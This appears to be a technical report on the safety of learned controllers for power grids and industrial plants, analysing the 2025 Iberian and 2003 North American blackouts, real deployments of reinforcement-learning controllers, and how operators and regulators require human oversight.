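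Voltage depends on reactive power. A power line produces reactive power in an amount that depends on its voltage, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 60 at its usual current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 15, and the surplus of 45 raises the voltage nearby. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to raise voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so equipment close to the surplus has to absorb it.

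At 12:03, voltage and power in Spain and Portugal began oscillating about 0.6 times a second, and continued for about five minutes. Investigators traced this to electronic converters in one area of southern Spain. At 12:19 a slower, familiar oscillation began, in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. The Spanish operator reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These steps stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Reconnecting lines and reducing exports left less current on many lines, so those lines absorbed less reactive power, and disconnecting reactors removed some of the absorption directly.

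The voltage rose quickly from 12:32:00, as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
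| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant absorbed less when it reduced its output and nothing when it disconnected. The voltage then rose further, to the level at which protection systems disconnected more plants. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

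The panel found no single cause, but voltage control was the main weakness. Wind and solar plants could have adjusted to the voltage if the rules had required it. Several large conventional generators often absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators switched the reactors by hand. About 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia from spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

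Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, put more of the responsibility on the generators. It maintained that the reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to provide the continuous voltage control the rules required. Both explanations can be true, because a reactor can only be on or off, and some were off when the voltage rose.

### North America, 2003

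The 2003 blackout developed much more slowly. BTW Media recounts that at about 14:14, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, so its operators no longer got automatic warnings when lines failed. At 15:05:41 one of its 345-kilovolt lines disconnected after touching a tree. Two more 345-kilovolt lines failed within the hour, and from 15:39 the 138-kilovolt network in northern Ohio began to collapse. At 16:05:57 another large line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region. By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into several islands.

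The three lines failed for the same reason, making this a common-cause failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy had not kept trees under control along any of them.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | about 50 million | more than 50 million |
| Demand lost | 61,800 MW | about 31,500 MW |
| Time from first line loss (2003) or voltage rise (2025) to collapse | about 65 minutes | about 90 seconds |
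| Longest restoration | 4 days in parts of the United States; more than a week, with rolling blackouts, in parts of Ontario | about 16 hours |

Estimates of the cost in the United States range from 4 to 10 billion dollars. In Canada, people lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

### What an N-1 check would have caught

A working N-1 check would probably have revealed the danger in time for operators to prevent the 2003 blackout. At 15:05 the grid could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of the line that failed moments later, and it survived that loss. The rules then gave the operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but nobody was checking whether it was. FirstEnergy's staff were not using their contingency-analysis software, and the regional coordinator, working from out-of-date data, missed a violation of the N-1 criterion. A correct check would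 have given the operators most of an hour to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the investigators' conclusion that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area.

Digital Substation reports that operators' joint calculations showed the Spanish grid, by contrast, to be N-1 secure throughout that morning. The Granada transformer carried only 355 MW, less than 2% of Spanish demand, and a national grid should easily tolerate losing it. The calculations did not account for how one loss would lead to others. Many plants had protection settings that disconnected them too early or without the required delay, and at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. A simulation that assumed every plant would behave as required could have shown a secure grid when the real one was close to a cascade.

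A grid can also pass a security check that covers only part of the problem. Three weeks later, high voltage blacked out all of North Macedonia. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) reports that regional coordinators had judged the grid N-1 secure for power flows, although the same analysis predicted excessive voltage at every 400-kilovolt node in the country. The national operator had not sent a model of its grid for that day, so the coordinators used one from five days earlier. Transformers disconnected one after another between 02:26 and 04:59, until about 485 MW of demand was lost.

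Power grids are also vulnerable to two losses in quick succession. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and other lines became increasingly overloaded, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Operators had almost no time to prepare for the second loss.

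A safety filter that checks a learned controller's actions against a contingency list would have these same gaps. Spanish operators followed an agreed protocol to counter the oscillations, and their actions left voltages within the permitted range. A filter with the same limits and assumptions about power plants would probably have approved those actions.

### Whether training would have prepared a controller

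ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the panel called the event unprecedented because no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had involved a series of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. A controller trained only on earlier records of that grid could not have learned about this kind of cascade. Bialek calls the blackout the first major one caused by overvoltage, and notes that researchers had mostly studied voltage that falls too low.

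The individual factors were less new. The panel noted that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and North Macedonia's operator had seen excessive voltage on spring and autumn nights in previous years. Engineers could therefore have included high-voltage conditions in a training simulator before April 2025. But to reproduce the cascade, they would also have needed the plants' actual protection settings, many of which did not match the rules. They would also have had to model small rooftop solar systems, which disconnected in large numbers and which grid operators mostly could not monitor.

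The reward used to train controllers in *RL2Grid* grows with spare line capacity and has no term for voltage. Reconnecting lines and cutting exports both free up line capacity, so we can infer that the reward would probably have risen while the danger grew. If a controller also followed the idle rule, which lets it act only when a line is near its limit, it would probably have done nothing about the voltage. Designers can easily add a voltage term, and the blackout gave them an obvious reason to, but it is harder to identify a missing term before a blackout reveals it.

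The events of 2003 were more like the scenarios in the standard benchmarks used to train controllers. It was a hot August day, but demand in FirstEnergy's area peaked at 12,165 MW, well below its record of 13,299 MW, and the trouble began with lines failing one at a time. Simulated grids reproduce all of this. But a controller trained on these benchmarks would always have had accurate data about the grid, whereas the regional coordinator in 2003 had stale data. It also would not have learned to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which the investigators thought FirstEnergy should have done, because benchmark scenarios end as soon as any demand goes unmet.

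### Where automation helped and where it did harm

Before the 2003 blackout, control-room staff had come to depend on automated alarms, and when the alarms stopped, the staff did not realise how far conditions had deteriorated. A learned controller running separately from the failed software, with its own measurements, might have detected the first line loss and warned them, but so might a second, conventional alarm system. A learned controller on the same computers could have failed along with the alarms.

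NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by North America's grid reliability organisation, excludes the alarm failure from its list of causes. It attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees. FirstEnergy had not done the planning studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to voltage problems, and a software controller designed without those studies could have missed the same vulnerability.

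In the 2025 blackout, existing automation contributed to the failure and did not stop it. Protection systems disconnected power plants to save them, just when the grid most needed those plants to absorb reactive power. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for falling frequency caused by a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also takes current off the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. Operators had earlier set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power, so it kept exporting electricity while Spain was running short.

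The missing automation may have mattered as much. The panel recommended switching reactors automatically and having generators respond to voltage wherever possible. Both are ordinary feedback control, which needs no learning, and ENTSO-E describes the panel's solutions as already deployable. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, the Spanish operator had already identified the weakness in the rules for renewable plants. It was waiting for regulators to approve a change, a delay that a more sophisticated controller would not have removed.

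Faster control might well have prevented the 2025 blackout, but most of the learned controllers tested on simulated grids would have been too slow because they act only every five minutes. About 78 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the last large disconnections in the table, so such a controller would have had only about a one-in-four chance of making even one decision in that time. It could have helped more by keeping larger reserves of reactive power during the preceding half hour, if its training had rewarded this.

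### How often existing protection goes wrong

Defenders of learned control can point out that existing protection systems often respond incorrectly. Engineers call this a misoperation, whether the system disconnects equipment unnecessarily or fails to disconnect it when needed. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of North America's regional reliability bodies, defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all operations of protection systems. It also notes that NERC's 2025 *State of Reliability* report named misoperations as an area of concern because they can make an event much more severe.

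In the last quarter of 2025, protection systems in western North America operated 1,223 times and misoperated in 53 of those cases (4.3%), according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. The rate in the Midwestern region was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *NERC MISOPS*, found that unnecessary disconnections are by far the most common kind of misoperation, and that misoperations have worsened most past cascading outages.

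The 4.3% misoperation rate can't be compared directly with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, because it is a share of the occasions when protection acted, and a relay may go for years without acting. It also counts errors that did no harm. The western grid's 53 misoperations in a quarter amount to about 210 a year at that pace. WECC typically records fewer than one event a year in its more severe categories, so the grid evidently withstands nearly all of these errors.

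The grid can tolerate most relay errors because they affect only one piece of equipment, and the N-1 criterion ensures that the grid can lose any one piece. The errors are also usually scattered in time and place. The Spanish disconnections were dangerous because rising voltage triggered them together. A learned controller that made one wrong switching decision a week might be tolerable for the same reasons if its errors were small, unrelated and easy to reverse. A controller in charge of a whole region could have the same error rate and still be much more dangerous, because one mistake might involve several lines at once, or the same flaw might cause a series of mistakes during a storm.

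The fairest comparison for a learned grid controller would be with special protection schemes (also called automatic remedial schemes), which resemble it more closely than ordinary relays do. But published error rates for these schemes are much harder to find than rates for protection systems as a whole, so there is no convenient benchmark for a learned controller.

### Few blackouts and few records of near misses

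Investigators have few major blackouts to study. UKERC quotes an estimate by the energy researcher Keith Bell that one or two major power outages happen somewhere in the world each year, on grids with quite different equipment and rules. The outages also vary greatly in size. Two well-documented blackouts can show that a mechanism is possible, but they are too few to estimate how likely it is.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because investigators start from a blackout and work backwards. They can establish that light line loading, oscillations and a shortage of voltage support came before the Spanish collapse. If the same combination had occurred on 20 earlier days without harm, the chance of a blackout on such a day would be about one in 21. If it had occurred harmlessly on 2,000 earlier days, the chance would be about one in 2,000, and an operator might reasonably respond differently.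 Engineers need records of the days without a blackout to tell which estimate is closer.

The official European incident scale would have missed many of those days. An extract from the panel's final report, reposted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), explains that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and none of the oscillations before the blackout met any of its criteria either. If operators had stopped the cascade after those 16 seconds, the scale would have recorded the lost generation and the lost transformer, but not the high voltage or the earlier oscillations.

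Even after a blackout, some of the evidence is missing. The Spanish panel could not explain why some of the 208 MW of small wind and solar generation had disconnected or quickly reduced output in the minute before the cascade. In North Macedonia, a failed backup power supply had cut off access to the control centre's historical data a month before the blackout, so investigators had to work from records kept at individual substations and by neighbouring operators.

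Case reports are also biased towards the new technology in one respect, because they cover only failures of the existing system. A designer can use them to list blackouts that a learned controller might have prevented, but not blackouts it would have caused on days when human operators coped. To find those, engineers would have to replay ordinary days and near misses with the controller in charge, in a simulator detailed enough to include voltage and protection. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation and save a shared model of the grid's state immediately after any major event, which would help supply material for these replays.

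## Where learned controllers already run, and under what conditions

A few companies have let learned controllers run real equipment for months or years. The best-documented cases are Google's data-centre cooling, a Japanese chemical plant and a Saudi gas plant. On transmission grids, the nearest published equivalent is a voltage controller in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. Most other grid projects have only produced forecasts or advice.

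### Cooling Google's data centres

From 2016, a system that Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them. This reduced the energy used for cooling by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Carrying out the recommendations took so much effort that operators asked whether the system could do it for them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applies the settings itself.

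Every five minutes, this system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy a list of safety constraints. Most of the grid policies described earlier choose an action directly instead of searching over predicted outcomes.

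Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, most of them versions of the filters and fallbacks already described. The system discards any action it has low confidence in. Operators write the main list of constraints, and the local control system at each data centre checks the AI's instructions again against its own list. If the AI system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time and return to the conventional on-site rules.

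Over nine months, the saving in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google kept the controller within a narrow range of conditions and accepted smaller savings as a result. This may be one reason the 30% saving is smaller than the 40% reported for the recommendations, although the two figures may not use the same baseline.

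Gamble and Gao's figures stop in July 2018. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes the system in the present tense, but the 40% saving it quotes comes from the recommendation stage.

Other building owners have tried similar controllers. Su and colleagues report savings of about 9% and 13% when DeepMind and Google ran the cooling at two commercial sites, and of nearly 12% in pilot tests at small data centres belonging to the Canadian telecoms company TELUS. They consider buildings ideal for testing these methods because a mistake in one building poses little risk to the wider power system.

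### A distillation column in Japan

The chemical plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional automation ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and a sudden change in the weather could disrupt this.

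The plant's owner and the automation company Yokogawa started work on a learned controller in August 2020. They built a simulator of the plant and used it to train the controller by reinforcement learning. Engineers then checked the controller's decisions against live data and past operating data, including some from periods when something had gone wrong. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant.

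The controller took over the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran them for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met the required standard. The controller had to stay within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (which block an operation unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment remained active. The two companies had planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

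Operators could stop the controller at any time, but they were not always sure whether they should. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. To use an override well, an operator has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is sound or a mistake. The Yokkaichi operators had time to phone a colleague, and they could watch the liquid level, which the present version of the controller keeps within about 5% of its target. A grid operator in an emergency might have only seconds to decide, with hundreds of flows and voltages to watch.

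The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Steam consumption was 40% lower than under manual control. By the time of Sakura's talk, the controller had been running for more than four years without any problem caused by the model.

By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure show only that the controller fails less often than about once every 12 days. Four years of continuous running without a failure (about 35,000 hours) lower that limit to once every 16 months. That is respectable for a controller of two valves with other protection around them, but even the lowest safety integrity level requires a lower failure rate.

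It is also not quite clear how many versions of the controller this record covers. In 2023, Yokogawa said that the same model had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. The statements may refer to different shutdowns. When the staff gave their interview, they were preparing another version and planned to return to the current one if it did not work. This is a sensible way to handle retraining because the fallback is a controller that already has an operating record.

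### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since installed several controllers based on the same algorithm at Fadhili, a large gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco (Yokogawa, 2025). Together they run the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solution to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, after training them in a simulator, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still apply.

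Early results show reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, with far fewer manual interventions. When Yokogawa announced these figures in October 2025, it said the detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how long the controllers had been running.

Fadhili is a more demanding test than the distillation column. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* calls acid gas removal one of the most dynamic parts of a gas plant, and the hydrogen sulphide it removes is highly toxic. The announcement does not report how often the safety functions had to intervene, which would help readers judge the controllers separately from the protection around them.

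### Voltage control in Jiangsu

In November 2019, State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary installed a learned voltage controller in its control centre. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the controller reads the grid's state every five minutes and calculates voltage targets for 12 generators at five power plants serving the city of Zhangjiagang. It is designed to keep voltages and line flows within their limits and to reduce the energy lost in the lines.

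Over six weeks, the researchers collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The controller produced valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. In 1,019 snapshots, the voltage was outside its limits somewhere on the grid. The controller fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

At a rate of 99.41%, the controller left about 43 snapshots without valid settings, or one for every 14 hours of operation in the data. Some of these failures may have happened early, since the controller struggled with the first 150 snapshots. The separate test of the trained controller is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers duplicated the data before shuffling it into training and test sets, so most of the test snapshots probably appeared in training too.

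These results also seem to describe advice rather than direct control. Diao and colleagues calculated the effect of each action with the operators' power-flow software, so the published figures combine real grid states with simulated responses. They mention a separate pilot project, then under way, in which the controller would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone without a person in between.

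*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports further tests in a provincial control centre in East China. One controller, trained on about 6,000 snapshots, corrected every voltage violation in about 3,000 others within two attempts. Another adjusted the output of up to 150 generators by at most 5% and kept five busy transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. The researchers tested the learned actions on top of the grid's conventional automatic voltage control, which stayed in operation. Here too, the results appear to come from power-flow software, which checks each suggestion before anyone carries it out.

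The Jiangsu team updated its controllers twice a week, and the 2025 paper recommends daily updates. Frequent updates adapt the controllers to changes in the grid, but each version has such a short operating record that nearly all the assurance has to come from the checks on each action.

### What the deployments have in common

The owners do not say how quickly a bad decision could cause harm, so the table gives the best available indication, usually how often the controller acts or how often people acted before it was installed.

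| | Google cooling | Yokkaichi chemical plant | Fadhili gas plant | Jiangsu grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | Cooling equipment | Two valves on one column | Acid gas removal unit | Voltage targets of 12 generators |
| How fast harm could develop | Unpublished; controller acts every 5 minutes | Unpublished; people adjusted the valves every 15 minutes | Unpublished; a fast-changing part of the plant | Within about 90 seconds, judging by Spain in 2025 |
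| Limits | Two sets of constraints; no low-confidence actions | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown | Existing safety functions | Power-flow check against voltage and line limits |
| Fallback | On-site rules | Conventional system, with manual control of the valves | Existing plant control system | Not described; conventional voltage control in the later East China tests |
| Who can override | Data-centre operators | Plant operators | Not described; operators still intervene at times | Not described |
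| Published length of operation | Nine months of results to July 2018; reportedly still in use | 35 days, then more than four years | Not stated; announced October 2025 | Six weeks of results |
| Published result | Energy per unit of cooling down 12%, later 30% | Steam use down 40% | Amine and steam down 10–15%, power down 5% | Valid settings in 99.41% of cases; losses down 3.6% in simulation |

The three industrial controllers each run one process on a larger site, and each has a conventional system as backup. Their owners introduced all three in stages. Google and the Yokkaichi plant had people carry out their systems' recommendations before letting the systems act directly.

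The evidence that the process has to be slow is weaker. The distillation column was slow enough for people to manage it with an adjustment every 15 minutes, but the process at Fadhili may not be. The possible harm is not always small either, since an accident at a gas plant can kill people. Separate equipment limits the harm there because it can stop the process safely whatever the controller does. Grids have relays, but these protect individual pieces of equipment, and in Spain they together spread the failure.

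Like the others, the Jiangsu controller has conventional controls around it, but voltage can collapse between two of its decisions. If it left the grid vulnerable, faster systems would have to deal with the consequences.

Sakura's advice to other companies suggests another condition. ENEOS did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well, so it looked for a task that still needed frequent manual adjustment. A learned controller had an obvious benefit there, and operators already knew how to do the job by hand. A learned controller for grid topology would also have an obvious benefit, because operators currently make little use of topology changes. But that also means they may have less experience to fall back on if a controller starts making hundreds of changes and then has to be switched off.

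The other power-sector deployments that Su and colleagues list are also fairly limited in scope. Dubai's electricity utility and Siemens Energy installed a learned tuning system on four gas turbines. In China, a controller called DeepThermal adjusted combustion at four coal-fired plants and raised combustion efficiency by up to half a percent in experiments lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Su and colleagues conclude that industry has so far used such controllers in small, low-risk systems. They advise against using them for relay protection, which has to work within milliseconds for every kind of fault, or for the central dispatch of power plants, where conventional optimisation gives stronger guarantees.

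### Forecasts and advice in grid control rooms

Grid operators use machine learning most readily for forecasting, where a person decides how to act on the output. In its 2025 white paper, ERCOT named two current uses, neither of which involves controlling equipment. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other detects unusual market prices.

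PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has published an account of projects it dropped, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024). One was a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It did exceptionally well for some connections, but PJM abandoned it because a team of volunteers had built it and nobody had time to maintain it. Another tool could show disturbances in demand as a storm crossed the region, but didn't show operators how to respond. A third sorted maintenance tickets to find newly connected equipment, but the text needed so much preparation that PJM left the job to people.

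These projects failed because of problems with staffing, usefulness and complexity, which reports of successful trials rarely discuss, and not because a model did something dangerous. A learned controller would need at least as much maintenance. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4%, a distribution shift that nobody had planned for. Walter and colleagues add that models often get worse gradually, so it is hard to know when to retrain them or switch to a backup.

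Decision support is a step closer to control, because the system proposes an action. PJM's researchers developed such a tool after a storm in 2022. Sixteen transmission outages had left the grid at risk of a cascading failure, and PJM ordered a utility to disconnect customers as a precaution. PJM's existing procedures were designed for one contingency and one overloaded part of the grid at a time. The new method calculates how much demand to disconnect to relieve several overloads together, and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to cut. It passed its tests, but PJM's staff thought an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

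TenneT, which operates transmission grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has a project called the Control Room of the Future. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes a tool that the software company is developing for the project. The tool plans the grid's topology a day ahead, which suits decision support well because operators have hours to simulate the plan and reject the parts they dislike.

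TenneT and RTE also take part in AI4REALNET, a research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report, describes three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by a trustworthy AI system. The researchers defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and wrote programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. They run the tests in simulators, using Grid2Op for the power grid.

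The project's grid software is now available under the name AINETUS. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, lists it at the "sandbox" stage. The foundation's *AINETUS* page describes the software as support for operators who manage overloads through topology changes and redispatch, meant to extend their judgement, not replace it. In *AINETUS*, a presentation to the foundation's technical council, Bessa planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, which is still far from daily use in a control room.

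One AINETUS component is meant to predict when the learned agent is about to fail. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the project is also studying how to warn the operator when missing data make full autonomy impossible. Either warning could help an operator decide when to stop relying on the agent, if there were not too many false alarms.

An advisory system can also become a controller over time. If it makes a recommendation every five minutes, operators have 288 decisions to make a day. Checking each one properly may leave an operator little time for anything else, while approving them by habit adds little safety. Google's operators found this too much work and asked for automation. If grid operators come to trust their assistants, they may well ask for the same.

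### Acting without approval

None of the 2026 accounts of AINETUS describes a learned controller changing a transmission grid without a person's approval, and Su and colleagues' list of public deployments includes no such case. Diao and colleagues mentioned a pilot in 2020 that would qualify, but they published no results from it in that paper. A utility could be running such a controller without disclosing it.

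*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes practical deployment as still "nascent". The team, which included staff of the New England grid operator, tried a possible next step by testing a voltage controller on the operator's own grid model. They reduced the model from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 by merging those connected only by breakers, which still left it much larger than the standard test grids.

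They first asked whether a controller could cope with errors in the model it was trained on. On a smaller 200-bus grid, they trained one with impedances that were wrong by up to 20% on every line, then tested it with the correct values. It corrected voltages almost as well as one trained on an accurate model, but was worse at reducing losses. This is encouraging for training in simulators, but the errors were random. Leaving a mechanism out of the simulator, such as protection that disconnects power plants when voltage rises, could do more harm.

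A controller for the New England model was trained on 20 selected contingencies, each the loss of one or two components, and tested on ten new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage in a single step every time. This is weaker evidence than the number of scenarios implies, because they contain only ten different contingencies. If those ten were a random sample, the controller could still fail on up to about a quarter of all contingencies, since one that failed on 26% would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74¹⁰).

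### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Owners and vendors wrote nearly all the accounts of working deployments, and they would have little reason to publicize a controller that caused trouble. Yokogawa sells the controller used at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, and it sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk. In Yokogawa's customer story, plant staff put the controller's reliability at "100%". There is no reason to doubt that the plant runs well, and a customer that keeps a system for four years presumably finds it useful.

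Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published account is accurate. Suppose ten plants each install a controller that has a 50% chance of causing a serious problem within four years. On average, five will have a clean four-year record to publish. If the other five publish nothing, readers will see five successes and no failures. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many plants had tried a learned controller and how many had switched it off.

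Owners could make their records more informative by publishing how often a limit blocked an action, how often operators took over and how close the process came to an emergency shutdown. These events are far more frequent than accidents, so a few years of data might reveal a trend. The accounts of Google's and Aramco's controllers do not include such counts. The only comparable figure is the Yokkaichi plant's 35 days without a manual takeover.

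Four years is also very short compared with the intervals between the failures that concern grid operators. Even a controller that causes a disaster every ten years on average has a 67% chance of getting through four years without one, compared with 96% for a controller that causes one every century.

Vendors could gain experience faster by pooling records from many sites. A hundred distillation columns running for four years would provide 400 years of operation, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 130 years if the controllers and conditions were similar enough to count together. Grid operators, with one grid each, would find this much harder.

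## What operators, regulators and standards bodies require

Because there is so little operating experience with learned controllers, most grid operators and their regulators have settled on the same safeguard, a person who can reject the computer's advice. Few have said what evidence would persuade them to do without that person.

### Grid operators want advice

In November 2024 NERC, whose reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, drawing on an industry survey. In it, NERC held that learned systems may inform operators, but operators should make the final decision. This fits NERC's existing rules, which require grid operators to fill the control-room jobs that affect reliability with people who hold a NERC certificate, and there is no equivalent examination for software.

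NERC does not oppose the technology. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* responded to a US Department of Energy request for ideas on how AI could improve the grid's reliability, security, operation and planning. NERC's strongest action on AI since then has concerned data centres as customers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined about 33,000 MW of data-centre demand and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. This also matters for learned controllers, because a safety filter that simulates each action needs a model of how large customers will react.

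Operators elsewhere have similar preferences. ISON (2024), a brief by six system operators, lists topology optimisation and rapid contingency analysis among the possible uses of AI, but as automated decision support. So operators are interested in the task researchers train their controllers on, as long as the result is a recommendation.

Control-room culture may be part of the reason. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, describes that culture as reluctant to simplify, deferential to expertise and attentive to the current state of the system. People who work this way have little use for a policy that proposes an action without a reason, even if the action is correct.

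The American industry has also started to develop a common way of judging these systems. In August 2026 EPRI (2026), a non-profit energy research organisation, announced a project called SAFERai.power, which is to produce three things:

- a framework that describes failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and sorts uses of AI into tiers
- templates in which suppliers and utilities record their evidence about a system
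- an open-source tool for assessing the risk of a particular use

The founding members include NERC, PJM, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Exelon, and suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. EPRI's announcement sets no maximum failure rate or minimum amount of testing. Shared templates could still be useful if they required suppliers to disclose how often a limit blocked an action or a person took over. Involving suppliers helps because they hold much of the necessary data, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements light.

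### American regulators are taking inventory

No US state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, according to a legal guide published by Mondaq (2026). Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

New York followed on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must then file updates twice a year, which the commission will use to decide what regulation is needed (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Regulators are concerned that utilities' increasing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). A version of Walton's article in Utility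 Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* adds that utilities must disclose their procedures for AI, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. This definition clearly covers advisory tools and, read literally, might also cover conventional contingency-analysis software. A long inventory would therefore not necessarily mean that a utility relies heavily on learned systems. The uses already known in New York include predicting outages, forecasting demand and finding overgrown trees in drone images, none of which involves a learned controller operating the grid.

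In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator for a similar review. It would cover each system's purpose, the level of human oversight and the role of outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Such inventories could partly correct for the selective reporting of successful trials, but a list of systems in use omits those a utility tried and switched off, which may be the most informative.

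Some existing rules restrict learned controllers indirectly. NERC's cybersecurity standards require strict control over changes to any system with access to critical grid computers, and Mondaq notes that utilities may struggle to comply if they update their models often. An American operator that wanted to update a controller twice a week, as the Jiangsu team did, would probably need an automated approval process that its auditors accepted.

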